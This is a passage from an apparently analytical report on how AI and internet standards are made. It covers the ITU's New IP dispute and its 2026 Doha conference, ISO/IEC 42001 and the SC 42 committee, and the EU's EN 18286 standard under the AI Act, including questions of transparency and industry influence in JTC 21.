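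The best evidence for a political purpose is that a Chinese ministry put its name to the New IP paper alongside Huawei and two state-owned operators. This makes it hard to describe the paper as purely Huawei's idea, though it does not show what the ministry wanted.

Teleanu thinks Huawei's aim was most likely commercial. If the company could shape the new protocol from the start, it would have products ready before its competitors. Huawei broke no written rules, and it seemed willing to compromise because it risked losing large markets over an incompatible standard.

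Huawei also remained active in the IETF. In Teleanu's figures, its employees made up 7.5% of IETF document authors, just behind the American company Cisco at 7.9%. But Chinese entities held only 3% of IETF working group chair posts, against 56% for American ones. Chinese organisations therefore had little say over what IETF groups put on their agendas, which gave them a reason to take a large proposal to the ITU even if they had no interest in government control.

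The outcomes partly support the sceptics. Both proposals failed even though a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, was the ITU's secretary-general from 2015 to 2022, a period that covered both disputes. The secretary-general cannot approve a standard, and the consensus rules made it easy for a few determined governments to delay one.

The concern still has some basis. China Telecom's draft stayed on the faster track until other governments noticed it and objected. Consensus protects against a bad proposal only if an opponent reads it, sends a delegate and keeps objecting, sometimes for years. Human-rights groups rarely have the money or staff to do this, as Chatham House points out. China may have hoped to spread its political norms through the ITU and achieved very little, so evidence of its aims is weaker evidence of its influence than its opponents often assume.

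### The ITU's growing AI mandate

The ITU's authority to work on AI comes from its member states. In Bucharest in 2022 they adopted Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications. The standardisation assembly in New Delhi followed with Resolution 101 in 2024, and the development conference in Baku with Resolution 91 in 2025. Egypt promoted an AI resolution at the 2025 conference. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that the resolution directs the ITU's development sector to provide technical help and training, particularly to developing countries, and that Egypt had to answer concerns from regional groups and individual states before they agreed.

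By March 2026 the ITU had more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress. That number overstates its role in AI safety because it includes work on managing mobile networks, predicting speech quality and compressing images. Study Group 21 alone, which took over the multimedia work of the group that handled the facial-recognition draft, has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations.

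The work closest to AI safety is in Study Group 17, which deals with security. It is developing standards on threats from AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) and on how to establish an agent's identity and decide whether to trust it. Study Group 13 is working on how agents communicate over telecoms networks. The ITU has also published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes, the first results of a joint project on authentic media.

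### The Doha conference

The plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, meets every four years and met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. States have even more control there than in study groups. Only member states and the State of Palestine could submit proposals. Companies and civil-society groups could attend as observers but not vote, and the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) notes that sector members have few chances to speak in the main meetings.

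The Internet Society went to Doha wanting the ITU to limit its AI studies to its technical field and coordinate them with other standards bodies and UN processes. It also opposed making cybersecurity a priority theme in the ITU's strategic plan. The Internet Society advocates for the IETF's way of working, so it has an interest in a narrow mandate for the ITU, but its argument has some force because so many AI projects overlap.

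According to IT-Online, states agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI and to support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications technology. They also agreed to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. The published summary does not mention testing powerful models, limiting what they may do or reporting accidents.

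Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the result as an expansion of the ITU's AI work. The summary fits that description, but it ties the standards to communications technology, which is close to the limit the Internet Society had requested. The exact terms are in the Final Acts, the conference's formal record of its decisions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November that only authorised ITU users could open the provisional version. The public therefore could not check what instructions the AI resolution contained, or what states had removed from earlier drafts.

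Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts. A delegation can leave without signing for many reasons, including a lack of authority from its government, so the other 21 did not necessarily object to anything about AI.

The disputes that became public were about the internet. One concerned the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border telecoms services. When states revised it in 2012, 89 signed the new text and 55 at the conference did not, largely because of disagreements over the internet. Before the ITU conference in Doha, some states wanted to reopen treaty negotiations, while others wanted to stop reviewing the treaty altogether. According to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, a group of African countries submitted an amendment on the review process on 7 November, two days before the conference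 began.

Other proposals covered IP-based networks, the security of domain names and how network operators pay one another. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how states had settled any of these proposals. Similar arguments had come up in Bucharest in 2022. The business group USCIB reported with approval that American negotiators there had resisted broader changes to a resolution on IP-based networks.

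States also elected the ITU's leaders for the next four years. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who succeeded Zhao, won a second term as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Seizo Onoe kept his post as head of the standardisation bureau, the radio and development bureaus got new directors, and both China and the United States won seats on the council that supervises the ITU between conferences, as Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) reported.

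The Doha priorities guide the ITU's work and do not oblige any company to make its AI safer. The drafts on AI agents could eventually matter more if regulators or buyers start to require them. A government that considers identifying AI agents a policy question would do well to say so early, while it can still ask for the approval process that lets it block the text.

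## ISO/IEC 42001 and the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds, sells or uses. Companies can ignore the ITU's AI standards without much consequence, but ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to ignore because auditors certify companies against it and customers can ask for the certificate. It came out months before the EU adopted the AI Act. European standards bodies must consider international work before drafting a standard, but they still wrote their own.

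### The committee

ISO and IEC handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, which agreed in 2017 to set up SC 42, a subcommittee on artificial intelligence. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, where it added societal concerns to its programme.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has grown quickly. In 2019 it listed 22 voting members, each a national standards body. ISO counted 31 at the end of 2020, when SC 42 had published six standards. By September 2025 it had 49 voting members and 26 observers, 40 published standards and 61 active projects, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts take part, and about a third of the member countries are developing countries.

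No single country can decide much by voting. If all 49 members vote on an enquiry draft and nobody else does, 33 must approve it, and 13 votes against are enough to stop it.

Companies take part through employees who join a national committee, which can nominate them to the working groups that write the drafts. Other organisations take part as liaisons, which can comment but not vote. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Commission among the liaisons.

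### American, Chinese and European roles

The 2025 business plan names the holders of 19 posts in SC 42 and its joint groups with other committees. EU countries held six, including four for Ireland. The United States held four, including the chair and the committee manager. Japan held three and the United Kingdom two. China held one, as head of the working group on computational approaches, and Australia, South Africa and Switzerland held one each.

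China's position across ISO as a whole is much stronger. The United States Studies Centre found that China held 21 leadership posts in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-most of any country, and that it was a voting member of 763 ISO committees. But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts. At IEC, China ran 15 committee secretariats in 2024, against 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. A country's total across all subjects is therefore weak evidence of its position in a particular committee.

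Counting experts by nationality can also hide who employs them. SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, comes from the American national body, but in 2018 the analysts Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks pointed out that he was a senior director at Huawei. He could therefore be counted as American or as a Chinese company's employee, though neither label shows that he favoured anyone. A multinational with offices in five countries can also support experts in five national delegations.

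The editors of drafts may matter more than the committee chair. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the editors that SC 42 reappointed for 11 projects in October 2020. Four projects had British editors, two had German editors and two had a French editor. India, Japan and China each supplied the editor for one project, and the United States, which held the chair, supplied none.

ISO and IEC do not publish their members' proposals or voting patterns, so researchers cannot follow individual proposals into the final text of the joint AI committee's standards, as they can try to do at 3GPP.

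### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's most important choice about ISO/IEC 42001 was to make it a management-system standard, which covers how organisations run their AI work. The committee made this choice before anyone drafted the text. It set up an advisory group on such a standard in October 2019, approved a study justifying the idea in April 2020, and approved the project in October 2020. That approval fixed the standard's scope, whatever the experts later wrote about particular risks.

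ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) explains that SC 42 designed 42001 to align with the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, the data-security standard. Auditors and compliance departments already knew how to work with that format, since 27001 had nearly 40,000 certificates worldwide in 2017.

The first three clauses of 42001 cover its scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in the other seven.

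| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, whom its AI affects and which activities the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and give named roles responsibility for it |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat AI risks, assess the effects on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, trained staff and records |
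| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments at set intervals or after major changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and report to senior management |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and prevent them from recurring |

An annex lists 38 controls, or specific safeguards, grouped under nine headings. They include checking the quality of data, testing a system before release, keeping event logs and telling users what they need to know. A company compares its planned measures with this list, then writes a "statement of applicability" that records the controls it has chosen and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. It can also add its own controls.

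ISO/IEC 42001 is flexible enough for a hospital, a bank and a chatbot developer to use, so two certified companies may have quite different safeguards.

### What a certificate proves

To get a certificate, a company hires a certification body. The auditors usually begin with the documents, then visit, interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the company does what it has written down. They return for shorter checks in the following years and a full audit every third year. In July 2025 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for these auditors, including specialised knowledge of AI.

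ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum rate at which models must refuse dangerous requests, a limit on their capabilities or a standard test for either. A developer that releases a model only if it refuses 99% of dangerous requests and one that accepts 80% can both pass the audit, provided each has a documented process for choosing its threshold, runs the test and acts on the result. A company can also restrict the certificate to some of its products or offices.

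Certification can still improve safety. A company that must name a responsible manager, keep records and investigate failures is more likely to notice a problem, and a regulator can later check what the company knew. Cihon gives the comparable example of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certifying a site could cost over $100,000. The standard spread better practices among middle-tier firms but did not solve the larger environmental problems.

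AI companies adopted 42001 quickly. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed in January 2025. Those certificates are evidence about the companies' procedures, and finding out how a particular model behaves still requires testing it.

### Cihon's case for joining early

Cihon based his 2019 advice to laboratories on a worry that countries competing for AI companies would weaken their own regulation. He argued that international standards could counter this because the bodies to write them and the means to make them binding already existed. Technical experts also have more direct influence in a standards committee than when they testify to a parliament.

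Cihon recommended SC 42 over IEEE, the engineers' association behind Wi-Fi, which was then further along with its AI standards. Governments often cite ISO standards in regulations, and he found no similar mandates for IEEE's. But of the leading AI laboratories, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. He expected AI standards to become more political, as telecoms standards had.

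Cihon published in April 2019, six months before SC 42 set up its advisory group on management systems, so a laboratory that followed his advice could have helped decide what form 42001 took. SC 42 proved a sensible choice of committee, since it produced a standard that companies certify against and lawmakers cite. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large AI companies, consider becoming a liaison, and it now is one.

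He predicted less accurately which part of SC 42 would matter most. He thought researchers could achieve the most in the working group on trustworthiness, particularly on its technical report about the robustness of neural networks. SC 42 finished that report, but ISO/IEC 42001 has influenced companies and laws far more, and it came from the working group on foundational standards. In 2019, an AI researcher could easily have seen a management system standard as administrative work with less bearing on safety than the robustness report.

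The political conflict he expected has been mild so far. SC 42 has had no public dispute comparable to those over WAPI or 5G channel codes. Diab has chaired the committee since it was founded, and his term runs to the end of 2027.

The safety standards for fundamental research that Cihon wanted still do not exist. By 2025 SC 42 had started safety-relevant projects on testing AI systems, reporting AI incidents and the risks of generative AI. But its business plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) only once, as a "potential" topic for the group on computational approaches in five or more years. This record does not show whether earlier participation by more laboratories would have changed the programme.

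### Why Europe wrote its own standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. Adopting 42001 would have saved work because it was already available. But the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that 42001 did not fully match the final text of the Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Leon Smith, who convenes an SC 42 group on testing. CEN and CENELEC began a separate standard, EN 18286, in October 2024.

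The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, analysed the available standards in 2023 and 2024. The main problem it found was that international AI standards mostly treated risk from the organisation's point of view, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO's general risk management guidance defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which ISO/IEC 42001 shortens to the effect of uncertainty. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A company using ISO's definition can start from its own objectives, which may include protecting the public but may also mostly concern money and reputation.

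Suppose a flaw in a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 400 applicants a year, and fixing it would cost €200,000. Few applicants ever learn why they were rejected, so the company expects to pay only €50,000 a year in claims. For the company, the repair would take four years to pay off. But if each rejection costs the applicant €2,000 in lost earnings, the total harm is €800,000 a year, and the repair is worth making at once.

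ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. SC 42 published more detailed guidance on these assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. But under 42001 the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and selects the controls. Smith explains that a European standard supporting the EU AI Act could not let providers choose controls from a list in this way.

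CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that national bodies received for comment in October 2025, differs from 42001 in several ways.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems, especially those selling in the EU |
| Main aim | Responsible management of AI | Compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers |
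| Risks | Uncertainty affecting the organisation's AI work, with a separate assessment of effects on people | Explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who decides what is enough | Largely the organisation | The law, with some allowance for the provider's size |

The draft also has separate clauses for risks that could stop the management system from working and for risks from the product. An annex describes how to consult people whose rights the system might affect.

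Some of the mismatch came from timing. SC 42 approved the 42001 project in October 2020, and the Commission proposed the AI Act six months later. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act only in December 2023, the month 42001 came out, so SC 42 could not have matched the final wording. But the Commission's first proposal already included an article on quality management, and SC 42 had more than two years to respond to it.

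The more likely reason 42001 was not tied closely to European law is that SC 42 was writing for organisations all over the world. Most of them had no law like the AI Act to comply with, so a close tie would have made the standard less useful to them. A lack of European influence is a less convincing explanation. Of SC 42's 22 voting members in 2019, 11 came from countries that are still in the EU, enough to block any draft if they had voted together. The Commission also gave keynote speeches at SC 42's meetings in October 2021 and a year later.

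Europe could replace 42001 fairly easily because no machine had to work with it, whereas Wi-Fi makers facing WAPI would have had to change chips. The extra work fell mainly on the experts who drafted another text and on companies that had already prepared for the international one. Smith notes that the draft includes guidance for those companies and a table matching its clauses to those of 42001, so they can reuse some of their procedures.

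### Where SC 42's work carried over

European drafters rejected 42001 as a route to compliance but kept much of the management-system format. Their draft spends about six pages on management-system terms and only about one on terms relating to the AI Act. It has clauses on planning, support and performance evaluation, as recent ISO management standards do. This is a mild form of lock-in through wording, and the shared format may be useful because companies often have to run several such systems at once.

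SC 42's vocabulary has also spread. Its 2022 standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines basic AI terms, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in 2023. Later SC 42 documents rely on its description of an AI system's life cycle. In 2023 SC 42 also backed a request to make the text free, which removed one obstacle to copying it.

The EU's legal definition of AI, however, comes from the OECD rather than SC 42. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989 both describe an AI system as generating outputs for "human-defined objectives", and both resemble a definition the OECD published in 2019. When the OECD revised its definition in 2023 to include implicit objectives, EU legislators followed, and the final Act dropped the requirement that people define the objectives.

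SC 42 has also contributed directly to European work on the AI Act. By October 2025 its standard on system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was about to go to a vote as a draft European standard as well. A shared standard is easier to write for logging than for quality management, because engineers in different countries can record the same events even if their laws differ on which risks are acceptable.

Outside Europe, 42001 has gained some official recognition. The foundation behind AI Verify, a testing framework that began as a Singapore government project, has published a document mapping its framework to the standard. Several US state legislatures have gone further, using the standard to help define careful use of AI.

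Colorado's AI law of 2024 is the best-known example. It requires companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They must have a risk-management programme, and the law names 42001 and a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as benchmarks for it. A company that meets the law's requirements is presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state's attorney general can challenge this with other evidence. A company that finds and fixes a violation can also use compliance with either document as part of its defence.

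The future of that reference has been uncertain. Colorado's legislators tried to rewrite the law in August 2025 but could not agree, and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The governor and business groups kept pressing for a replacement. No company could rely on the presumption for the first two years after the governor signed the law.

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill naming ISO/IEC 42001, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, does not name the standard. The law offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow a NIST framework or "another nationally or internationally recognized" one. Because a competing standard could qualify as well as ISO/IEC 42001, the Texas wording is much less likely to lock in SC 42's choices.

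Some private buyers require the standard too. Microsoft, for example, asks for 42001 certification from some of its suppliers of AI systems. A buyer worried about a particular model can also require test results in the contract.

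## European standards for the AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which lists 13 things that the provider of a high-risk AI system must include in its quality management system. These include a strategy for complying with the Act, tests before, during and after development, procedures for handling data and reporting serious incidents, and a framework that makes managers and staff accountable. The effort should be proportionate to the provider's size, but the article does not specify how thorough each part must be.

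A European standard, EN 18286, now supplies much of that detail. It gained legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request. CEN and CENELEC adopted it four days after the EU postponed the duties it supports.

### From the first request to legal effect

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. On 22 May 2023 the Commission formally asked them for standards in ten areas and gave them until the end of April 2025. The experts started drafting before legislators had agreed on the final law. In 2025 the Commission replaced this request with one based on the Act as adopted.

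| Date | Step towards EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request |
| October 2024 | JTC 21 begins a European standard separate from ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry opens |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation in the *Official Journal* takes effect |

The enquiry date comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and the last two dates from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. During the enquiry, anyone could comment on the draft through a national standards body. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also credits ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, with contributing from the beginning.

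By October 2025 most of the programme was so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure for it. They let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to be published without a formal vote. If a draft skips that vote, national bodies have no chance to reject it after the enquiry. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. It said they attend meetings, explain the law and point out passages that would later prevent a standard from being cited, but do not vote or draft.

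That description is accurate but understates the officials' influence. Drafters have good reason to listen to them because they work for the institution that decides whether to cite the finished text. Five of the seven come from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

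The Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC for its final reviews. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should also avoid interpreting the law, which is difficult when the law requires an "appropriate" level of something. Requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 is almost entirely about the company, but the Commission still cited it, presumably because Article 17 itself puts the duty on the provider.

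### What compliance with EN 18286 proves

According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to conform with Article 17. The European Commission's 2025 request, however, describes the Act's presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system, while Article 17 concerns the provider. If a court ever had to decide the point, the wording of the decision that cited EN 18286 would matter as much as the standard itself.

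The presumption does not cover the requirements for the AI system, which JTC 21 is addressing in separate standards. Drafts of these standards carry the prefix "prEN".

| Article | Subject | Standard or draft | Cited by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | No |
| 10 | Data quality and bias | prEN 18283, prEN 18284 | No |
| 12–14 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | No |
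| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | No |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | No |
| 17 | Quality management | EN 18286 | Yes |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | No |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and follows EN 18286 in full. Authorities must presume that its quality management system is adequate, but they need not presume that its training data are representative, that the software makes few enough mistakes, or that a recruiter can overrule it. According to CEN-CENELEC's announcement, EN 18286 also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but a company can have procedures for a subject without meeting the Act's requirement on it. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the Article 9 risk management system, so the company has to build the latter without a cited standard for it.

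The unfinished standards also involve the harder choices, such as which test for bias to use. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women have the necessary qualification. A screening tool that makes no errors passes exactly those 70 people, so it satisfies any test that compares error rates between the sexes. But it fails a test that requires the women's pass rate to be at least four-fifths of the men's, because 20% is only two-fifths of 50%. The Act requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify which of these tests to use. If a cited standard specifies one, most companies will probably use it.

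CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* lists risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas the wider set of standards will cover. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a code of practice instead.

Some of the missing text may come from ISO and IEC. The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that certain international standards might still suit the Act, partly because many European experts had helped write them. CEN and CENELEC can adopt such a standard and submit it to the Commission for assessment.

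China's market regulator says the EU has adopted an international standard on processes for data quality in AI that was developed under Chinese leadership. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, reported by the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, officials said the standard would be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements. If so, early work at ISO and IEC carried over into Europe, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. But an international text that CEN and CENELEC adopt has no force under the AI Act unless the Commission also cites it.

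### How late standards changed the law

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, were due to start a year later. The first standard came out three weeks before the 2026 date.

Companies could legally have complied with the Act without standards, but it would have been harder. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, would have needed an outside assessor, because the Act lets them assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them.

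On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Once the Commission confirmed that enough support existed, providers of stand-alone systems would have had six months to comply and makers of products a year. The proposal also set final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, in case that confirmation never came.

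Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, so they made those two dates the fixed start of the duties. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for products. It appeared in the *Official Journal of the European Union* on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties would have begun.

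According to the regulation's second recital, compliance was more burdensome than expected partly because standards were delayed and partly because member states were late in setting up authorities and systems for assessing products. EN 18286 alone would therefore not have removed the problem.

The EU had earlier postponed cybersecurity rules for internet-connected radio equipment from August 2024 to August 2025, also because the standards were not ready. In both cases, a committee of experts with no formal power over the date affected when the rules began to apply. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 worked slowly on purpose, but a company that wants more time benefits when drafting takes longer. The Commission's original proposal would have strengthened the incentive to delay, at least until the final dates. With fixed dates, the duties begin even if the standards are late again,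 unless legislators agree to another delay.

Standards still in draft could be late. EN 18286 took 349 days to get from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to take effect on 2 December 2027, the day the first duties begin. Companies would then have no time to prepare. Skipping the formal vote would save some weeks, but a draft that needed extensive rewriting after its enquiry would probably miss the date.

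### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Experts can see one another's names on an internal platform, but it identifies them only by the national body that appointed them, so an engineer from a large American company may appear as a member of the Irish delegation. The Commission says it cannot see who employs the experts either.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, identified 143 participants. It found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. Because it had no public register to work from, these figures cover only the people it could identify.

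The Commission answered in January 2025 that the register contained more than 200 experts. If it held exactly 200, including all 143 that the group had found, then 57 were missing from the group's count. The corporate share would have been 36% if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and above 64% if all of them did. The Commission nevertheless acknowledged that industry still provided the majority of participants.

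A year later it gave the Ombudsman a different account, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed in the meantime, or some of the independents may have been consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory had counted with the companies. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the results are on the internal platform.

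Even a perfect headcount would show little about who decided what. The working group responsible for EN 18286 and the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment has a convenor from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. These positions are important, and they make it hard to sustain the simplest version of the capture argument, in which large technology companies run the committee.

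Money still limits what the smaller organisations can do. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but those grants cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission concedes that such groups struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. A large company, by contrast, can assign several engineers to JTC 21 for years.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objected that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but a weaker one against the Observatory's more modest requests that experts name their employers and consultants name their clients,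 since neither would exclude anyone.

The Commission's other concern was CEN-CENELEC's business model. National bodies earn money by selling standards, and CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. The code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about who said what in a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that such rules are inappropriate for standards with legal force, and two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice gave that argument some support.

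### Two judgments on harmonised standards

In the first case, James Elliott Construction had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to go under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard that put a European harmonised standard into effect, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret the European standard.

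In October 2016 the court said yes, treating the standard as part of EU law because the Commission had requested it and had given it legal effects by publishing a reference to it. The court also noted that the Commission had to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final draft before publication. The Irish court could still decide for itself whether the supplier had broken the contract, because the ruling did not make the standard a rule for every dispute.

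The judgment makes it difficult for the European Commission to disclaim responsibility for AI standards. Yet in January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the text of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC wrote them. The Ombudsman found that position hard to reconcile with the case law. By February 2026 the Commission recognised that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, although it still left the technical content to CEN and CENELEC.

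It also listed improvements it had made since the judgment. One was to cite standards in the part of the *Official Journal* reserved for legislation. Another was a handbook on European standardisation, though the edition the Commission refers to dates from 2015, a year before the judgment.

The second case was about public access to standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, which holds the copyright. The EU's General Court agreed with the Commission in 2021, but the Court of Justice overruled both in March 2024. It held that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, so an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose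 the standards.

The Commission interprets this right as beginning only when it cites a standard, because a draft has no legal effect. From October 2026 onward, anyone could therefore ask to read EN 18286. But the minutes that would show who proposed or opposed a particular clause can stay confidential. The Commission even argues that it must refuse access to such papers unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, because publication would hurt CEN-CENELEC's business.

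The reading is legally defensible, since the 2024 judgment concerned finished standards. But it gives the public the strongest right of access when the text is hardest to change. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, because anyone can read the draft and comment on it then. For EN 18286, the enquiry began almost a year before the citation. However, the enquiry does not show what the drafters had already considered and rejected.

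### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. In her opening letter of 26 September, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. She also explained that the subject mattered more for AI than for most products because CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones to protect fundamental rights.

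In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission's reply had clarified how the Commission monitors JTC 21 and what it had done to include more interests. She was not satisfied on transparency. She noted that the Court of Justice had never decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

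On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request was addressed to the Commission and included what it should ensure the standards organisations do, which fits her earlier view that the Commission cannot leave the process to private bodies. The Ombudsman cannot compel an institution, so the effect depends on whether the Commission agrees. The request came six weeks after EN 18286 took effect, so greater openness would mostly benefit the standards still to come.

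### Ways to reverse a choice

The EU can correct JTC 21's standards before or after citing them, and it can use several of its powers without the committee's consent.

| Power | Who can use it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cite | Commission | The standard creates no presumption of conformity |
| Citation with a restriction | Commission | The presumption excludes the weak parts |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |
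| Common specifications | Commission | Its own technical rules create a presumption instead |
| Revision | CEN and CENELEC | A new edition, which the Commission must assess and cite |

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission did not say how often it has used these powers, but individual cases show that most of them work. Refusals appear to be fairly frequent. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to review standards in other fields, drafts often had faults that led to rejection or further revision. Its officials now attend JTC 21's meetings partly to catch such faults earlier. The clearest negative decision in AI so far concerns ISO/IEC 42001.

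A milder option is for the Commission to cite a standard with a restriction. In January 2025 it cited three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment but withheld the presumption of conformity from products whose users could choose not to set a password. Manufacturers could still use the rest of the text, and the committee's weakest choice did not become the legal minimum. The Commission could do the same with an AI standard if, for example, most of it was sound but one test for bias was too lenient.

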